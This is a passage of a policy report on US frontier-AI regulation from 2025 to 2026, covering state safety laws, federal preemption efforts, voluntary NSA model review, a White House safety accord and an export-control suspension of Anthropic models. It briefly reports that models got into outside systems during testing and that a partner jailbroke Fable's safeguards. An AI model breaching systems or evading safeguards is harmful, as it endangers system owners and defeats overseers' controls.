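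| Biological models | Over 10^23 operations | No lower threshold | No lower threshold |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the main duties | $500 million, for the main duties |
| Plans to train a model | Reported to Commerce | Not reported | Not reported |
| Large computing clusters | Reported to Commerce | Not reported | Not reported |
| Safety framework | Not required | Published and binding | Published and binding |
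| Incidents | No separate duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2024 to January 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

State laws go further than Biden's order. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, whereas Commerce had to keep companies' answers secret. Companies must also follow those frameworks, while Biden's order only required them to describe their precautions. California also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The weak point of Commerce's proposed rule was that an official had to send a questionnaire before companies had to report, but California's duties apply automatically. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning towards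 its threshold, which closes the gap the proposed rule left for successive training runs.

But states get less information than Biden's order sought, and they get it later. The order called for companies to report large training runs while still planning them. In California, developers report a new model when they release it, or somewhat earlier through summaries on internal use. Commerce was to receive the results of safety tests, while California gets company-written summaries, which developers can redact to protect trade secrets or security. No state has a list of who owns the largest computing clusters. SB 53 also lacks the order's separate threshold for biological models, so it does not cover protein models the size of ESM3, which took only a hundredth of the operations needed to reach California's threshold.

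Senator Wiener's office said SB 53 wrote into law commitments that leading developers had already made voluntarily. This helps explain why it passed when SB 1047 failed, and why it probably changed less about how those companies work.

### Congress declines to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money, hoping to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opponents included Republicans who wanted to protect their own states' laws on children and on artists' voices and likenesses.

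House leaders tried again that autumn to include the provision in the annual defence bill. They met resistance in both parties and left it out of the text they released in early December, so it never came to a vote. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which pursued the same goal without Congress.

### Why the order could not override state law itself

An executive order cannot by itself block state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) made this objection to headlines announcing that Trump had blocked them. The Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Agency rules can also displace state law, but only where Congress has given the agency the power to make them. An executive order can displace state law only if it carries out a power that the president already holds, and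 no statute lets the president set aside state AI laws.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, citing its own limits on repeated appeals. The Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor a self-executing treaty had given Bush the power to override those limits. Trump's case for overriding SB 53 by executive order would be weaker, since it involves no treaty.

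Executive Order 14365 therefore told federal officials to put pressure on states in other ways:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and to set conditions that would deny some broadband money to the states that had them. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
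- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deceiving consumers overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state rules.

Little had come of most of this by late 2026. Commerce's list was due on 11 March 2026, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted in April, but it is unclear whether the department has published one. The delay matters because the order ties other steps to the list, including the FCC's proceeding. That proceeding could be the most direct threat to SB 53, but it would face a serious legal obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*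 (1986) that the commission cannot preempt state law without authority from Congress, and Congress created it to regulate communications, not the training of AI models.

Threatening to withhold broadband money could still influence a state that depends on it, even if a court would eventually reject the condition. But as of mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign of withholding any, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. The administration had sent Congress its policy framework, but a House draft on the subject had drawn heavy criticism from key members of both parties.

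In July the administration proposed action against state AI laws on ideological grounds. According to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), the proposal named Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

### The Colorado case

The Justice Department set up its task force in a January 2026 memo, where it listed unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds for suing. That argument has become harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

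The department's first opportunity came in Colorado, where it relied on a different argument. Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The law had no compute threshold and did not target catastrophic risks, but it was the only state law Trump's order singled out, on the theory that it might force AI models to give false results.

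xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. One of its targets was an exemption for AI used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued that this let companies treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution demands. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, which xAI would file after the state finished writing its rules (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

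Colorado's legislators moved first, repealing the state's 2024 law on 14 May and replacing it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The administration was probably not the main cause of the repeal, though it could reasonably call it a success. Governor Jared Polis had signed the 2024 law with open reservations and asked for changes, and legislators had already postponed it once, months before Trump's order. The lawsuit added to existing pressure within the state to change the law.

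Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold in October 2026 and that Weiser had scheduled a hearing for October 26 on rules for the replacement law. Colorado repealed the 2024 law before any court had ruled on the department's argument against it.

The Justice Department backed xAI in a second case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge refused to block the ban on 4 September. The judge's main reasons, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, were that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore largely leaves open whether the ban violates free speech. xAI appealed the same day.

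In both cases xAI had sued first. That may be why the Associated Press reported in June, two months after the Colorado intervention, that the White House had not indicated that it would take a state to court under the order. The department does not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Enforcement so far

Trump's threats do not seem to have deterred state legislators. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that they introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that some of the sponsors were Republicans. Illinois passed its frontier law almost unanimously.

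There is much less to report about enforcement of the frontier laws. Enforcement of New York's law does not start until January 2027. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, but incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish an anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied it. Without SB 53, the complaint would have been only that OpenAI broke a promise. It is unclear whether the attorney general has collected any penalty under the act.

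### Can the states replace federal oversight?

States, unlike the federal government, have put lasting legal duties on frontier developers. These duties never depended on the president, so they survived a hostile one. Foster's theory that policies last when strong groups want them, or at least do not mind them, also suggests these laws will last. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and most large developers already published something like the required framework. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, but companies that already comply have little reason to spend heavily to repeal it.

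Uneven state coverage matters less for frontier models than for laws like Colorado's, which protect people in one state and leave their neighbours without the same rights. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, and a safety framework published there can be read in any state. But this makes coverage depend heavily on California. If its legislature weakened SB 53, New York and Illinois would still have their own laws, but developers would feel less pressure to treat the common standard as settled. States also have little power over foreign developers with no American offices.

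Lack of expertise is a more serious limitation. Federal testers can call on specialists with access to classified information, while California does not test models at all. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, an estimate that still assumed the department would receive the incident reports. An official reading a company's summary of biological risks may be unable to tell whether the tests behind it were any good. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government but cannot make federal experts read them or share what they know.

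An unusual provision of California law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, rule or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting duty, if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A company that chooses to comply this way breaches California law if it does not meet the federal standard, so the state could make non-binding federal guidance enforceable. If a later president withdrew the guidance, the office would have to cancel the designation and the company would again have to report incidents to California.

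Courts could still narrow these laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court found that those parts probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could challenge the requirement to publish frameworks on similar grounds. California would answer that a company's description of its own product's risks is more like a manufacturer's safety disclosure, and the state would probably have the better argument.

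Congress is the larger threat to state laws. SB 53 expressly gives way wherever federal law preempts it, as the Supremacy Clause would require anyway. Wiener is open to some federal legislation and has suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Several current bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws alone, while others would override some of them. The 99 to 1 vote shows how hard it is to pass a ban that offers nothing in return, but a law that combined preemption with weaker federal duties might attract many more senators.

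## The 2026 order on frontier models and the White House accord

While states were passing these laws, the White House changed its position on frontier models. On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after revoking the 2023 order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before wider release. On 29 September, six companies signed a short safety agreement with him, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Participation in both is voluntary.

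### From an abandoned signing to an order

Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May and signed the order twelve days later. In between, David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, wrote on X that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The final text does not show what changed in the interim. Its voluntary design and its clause against licensing would have suited Sacks, but both may already have been in the earlier draft.

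The order was still a clear change of direction. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls it a "notable departure" for an administration that had consistently resisted proposals it thought might hold back AI. The commentary attributes the change to what new frontier models could do. Trump opened the order by taking credit for slashing Biden's "bureaucratic constraints" on developers, then acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

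### How the review works

Section 3 of the order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, sets out the review. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to design it. It has five steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
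2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

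The last step explains why the NSA is involved. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first, and early access gives defenders time to fix the flaws before attackers can look for them. In section 2, Trump also ordered a Treasury-led clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. He wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to be able to use covered models where appropriate.

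The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, and the period ends when the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. But a developer can decline at any step, and officials have no power under the order to delay a release if a model does alarmingly well in the tests.

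Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' statutory powers, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic.

### Compared with the 2023 order

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
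| Compulsion | Developers had to report | Developers choose whether to take part |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and the developer's own test results | Access to the model itself |
| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and loss of human control | Cyber threats |
| Lead agency | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA, which consult Commerce |
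| Threshold | Public: 10^26 operations in training | Classified: a score on cyber tests |
| Funding | Existing appropriations | Existing appropriations |

The 2026 order requests more from companies than Biden's reporting duty required, but it is voluntary. It allows specialists to test a model themselves if the company agrees, whereas Commerce under Biden could require a company to hand over the results of its own tests. The AI Safety Institute had already obtained that kind of testing access by agreement in 2024.

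The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. The choice of agencies fits this shift. Biden gave most of the work on frontier models to Commerce, where NIST deals openly with industry and academics. Under Trump's order, NIST is only consulted, and an intelligence agency decides which models are covered.

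Governor Newsom had complained that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and the new threshold measures danger more directly by testing hacking ability. But any developer could estimate whether a planned training run would exceed the old threshold of 10^26 operations, while under Trump's order it has to ask the government whether its model meets the new one. Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA has set the score sensibly or applied it equally to rival companies.

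Neither order appropriates money, because no president can do that by executive order. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had made no specific request for clearinghouse funding in the 2027 budget, and that the resources for developing the tests were also unclear. It says the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that a government store of model details and data on cyber threats would attract hackers.

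Trump's order relies on consent, which makes it more like the promises Biden obtained from AI companies in July 2023 than like the order Biden signed later. Skadden makes a similar comparison, noting that those companies had agreed to test the safety and security of their models.

### What existed by August

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework had met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The tests and the threshold were always going to be classified, but the order did not require officials to keep the framework itself secret. Because they have, outsiders cannot learn even what a company agrees to when it joins.

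The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review the framework. The fullest account is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, which casts some doubt on the claim that the framework was finished. Officials also told the companies that they would not seek to test open-weight models for now, a large exception because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download.

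Before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. It is also unclear whether the Treasury had the clearinghouse running by its 2 July deadline.

There is no public list of companies that have submitted a model under the framework, and attending a meeting does not prove that a company took part. The closest documented case is OpenAI's, which predates the framework. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White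 House decides that a model threatens national security. If she is right, the review is less voluntary in practice than it appears in section 3, but the pressure comes from powers outside the order.

### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during testing. On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House, and they signed the accord, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories besides Trump as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The White House later listed SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six companies.

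Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
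- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** to oversee the work and receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord covers more risks than the June order, which concerns only hacking. By including alignment and biological threats, it returns to much of what Biden wanted companies to report on, but it does not require them to tell the government anything.

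The four layers closely resemble the way large companies check their financial accounts, but Congress made much of the accounting structure compulsory after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have independent audit committees and created a board to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. AI auditing has no equivalent board, and under the accord each company chooses its own auditor.

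Trump signed an executive order the same day that directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a White House fact sheet. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also asked Congress to adopt the new term in law. The order did not put the accord into effect.

By 4 October Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The accord had no deadlines until officials from this task force met the six companies and the White House announced dates on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,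 lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

Companies must hire an auditor by December 31, which is easy to verify, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments do not include publishing an audit. The hiring deadline also falls a month before companies need minimum standards for the controls, so the auditors may at first have little to measure a company against.

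### What could make the accord enforceable

The accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false claims by businesses.

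The FTC may nevertheless have the best federal claim to enforce the accord. In 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* argued that the commission could enforce the promises companies had made to Biden, and the same reasoning applies to the accord. The FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, which can include publicly promising safeguards and not providing them. The commission would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That would be easier to show if a company advertised an audit it never carried out than if the audit was merely weak. The FTC would also have to be willing to sue companies that the president had just praised for "tremendous self-policing". Investors could sue a listed company that misled them about its controls, but they would generally have to prove that the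 company did so knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result.

California's SB 53 offers a more direct route because it makes large developers' published safety frameworks binding. If a company wrote the accord's controls into its framework, the state attorney general could enforce them. The accord's legal force would then come from the kind of state law that Trump had told the Justice Department to challenge.

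### A first step towards law, or a substitute for it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Mingyan Liu considers whether Trump's June order will lead to statutes or whether the administration intends to leave it in place indefinitely. Voluntary rules are quick to write, and companies that help draft them have less reason to fight them. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Two of its signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called it a start.

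Voluntary commitments have preceded binding rules before. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to Biden in July 2023, and more soon joined them. Biden's executive order came 101 days after the first announcement, and the White House said in 2024 that the order had built on those commitments. It went further in one respect by making reporting compulsory. California later wrote similar commitments into law in SB 53.

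The reporting duty Biden imposed lasted less than a year, and Congress never enacted it. The companies had agreed to keep their 2023 promises until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). More than three years later, no federal regulation covers them. In California, the voluntary commitments probably eased SB 53's passage, but Wiener had begun with a much tougher bill, so the pressure to legislate did not come from the commitments.

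At the federal level that pressure is weaker. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". Sacks took the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which sounds more like a reason to stop at the accord than to treat it as a first step. Liu warns that relying on such schemes for too long could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

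Other critics doubt that voluntary schemes work even while they last. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* distinguishes government review, which may help officials understand a risk, from accountability, which depends partly on independent checks that companies keep their commitments. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

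The accord looks more useful to future legislators than the June order's framework for testing models. Congress could copy the accord's four layers into a bill, and by the time it did, the companies would have some experience of what an AI audit involves and costs. While the June framework remains secret, legislators cannot easily turn it into law or judge whether it is good enough to make a law unnecessary, because they cannot see its terms or learn how many models the NSA has tested and what it found.

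### What a new president could end on the first day

A new president could revoke Executive Order 14409 with one signature, as Trump did with Biden's order. Section 5(c) prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, including to keep the review. The order also has features that Lowande and Poznansky associate with a higher risk of revocation. Trump signed it while his party held both houses of Congress, and it mostly calls for processes and plans rather than committing new staff or property.

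Some of what agencies did under the order would outlast its revocation. Trump told CISA to issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies. CISA's power to do so comes from a 2014 statute, so those directives would remain in force until CISA withdrew them. Section 4 made prosecuting AI-assisted hacking a priority. A new attorney general could drop that priority, but hacking would still be a crime. The NSA could keep using its tests on models whose developers agreed.

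The accord is harder to revoke because it is not an order. A new president could disband the task force and stop meeting the companies, but the safety teams, auditors' contracts and board committees would belong to the companies. Companies whose customers, insurers or investors value the audits might keep them. But a company can abandon them at any time, including while Trump is in office.

A president who wanted to end the government's review of frontier models might leave the order in place. The NSA could instead raise its classified threshold until no model qualified, or stop testing the models that did. If the framework were still secret, the public might never find out.

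## The June 2026 export-control directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that evening. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. This power does not depend on any AI executive order, so it would remain even if a president revoked them all.

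### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went to the public with filters that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it.

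Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the directive, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it also cut off Americans, whose access Lutnick had not restricted.

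| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to selected partners | Released to the public |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals; Anthropic disables it for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed US institutions, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | Still restricted |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
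| 1 July | Access restored | Available again worldwide |

The 26 June list included more than 100 companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On both 26 and 30 June, he changed the licence requirement itself rather than issuing a licence under it.

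In return for the full withdrawal, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which additional partners should get Mythos.

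### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Officials gave several explanations for the directive. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he gave Anthropic no details. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents a more specific explanation from David Sacks alongside Anthropic's account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

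Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

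Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards but considered the result minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

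Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, although outsiders with the Amazon report could check its claim about other models. Its account of CAISI's view is harder to reconcile with Kessler's. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, either CAISI had judged the risk differently on 12 June or something other than the jailbreak mattered more. Semafor had reported another possible reason, a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would explain the reference to foreign military intelligence and the restriction on Mythos better than a flaw in Fable's filters would. CAISI has published no assessment that could settle the question.

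Many observers suspected a political motive. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Two weeks later, however, officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which suggests that their worries about hacking extended beyond Anthropic. But they threatened only Anthropic with prosecution, and without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether the difference in treatment was justified.

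### How a letter can impose a licence

Export law covers software and technology as well as goods. A company normally checks an export against a public control list and applies for a licence if the list requires one. The bureau can bypass the list with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately.

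Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting chip exports to China, often followed by public rules. Nvidia received one under Biden in 2022 and another under Trump in 2025. The letters usually concern particular buyers or destinations, but Lutnick's covered every destination and every foreign national, including those in the United States.

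He could reach people inside the country because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco is legally the same as sending them to Canada. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

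Lutnick cited two grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

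A wilful violation of the act is punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum penalty for refusing to answer Biden's survey of AI developers was a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

The 2018 act's exemption from notice and comment covered the letter too. Kessler told Congress that the bureau had not put the letter through a review by other departments and did not have to. That answer fits the military intelligence ground better than the other ground, because the act's section on emerging technologies includes an interagency process and public notice. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, among them Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he could skip it. They also asked what evidence he had and whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard (Office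 of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

Anthropic also could not simply ask a judge whether the decision was arbitrary, because the act bars most lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the authority Congress gave them, but judges interpret the second kind of claim narrowly when Congress has barred the usual lawsuit. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court observed that such claims rarely succeed.

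### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic would probably be exporting technology if it sent Fable's weights to a foreign company. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send text to its servers and get text back, and it is doubtful that this counts as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the fullest argument that access to Fable is not an export. A deemed export requires the company to "release" technology or source code, and in a 2016 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and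 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign customers' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that members did not think the bureau already had that power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

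The government has two serious replies. The first is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, and a model that outsiders can partly copy through its answers is less well hidden than ordinary cloud software. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that object code carries a similar risk and the regulations still exempt it. The second reply, which Rozenshtein raises, treats the answers themselves as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without naming any controlled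 item that they would help someone make or use. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

The worldwide scope is a separate difficulty, because the military intelligence rule deals with named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the licence requirement applied equally to a hospital in Norway. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for a broad requirement. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but it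 does not give the government a legal power that the statute lacks.

The requirement could also be circumvented. The R Street Institute notes that people can disguise their location and that the directive did not stop an American from using Fable and forwarding the answers abroad.

The published arguments support Commerce's position most strongly for foreign employees who handle the weights and least strongly for ordinary users. Those employees included some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and Lutnick exempted them for Mythos on 26 June.

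No court has ruled on the directive. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a ruling, objected publicly but complied and negotiated.

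### A lasting power with short-lived uses

Unlike the Defense Production Act's survey power, the Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date. The military intelligence rule dates from January 2021, the last month of Trump's first term, according to a letter from Senator Wyden's office. It has survived two changes of president. Biden's officials left it in place, and Lutnick used it five years later. The next president will inherit the rule and an example of its use against an AI company. No judge has upheld or rejected that use.

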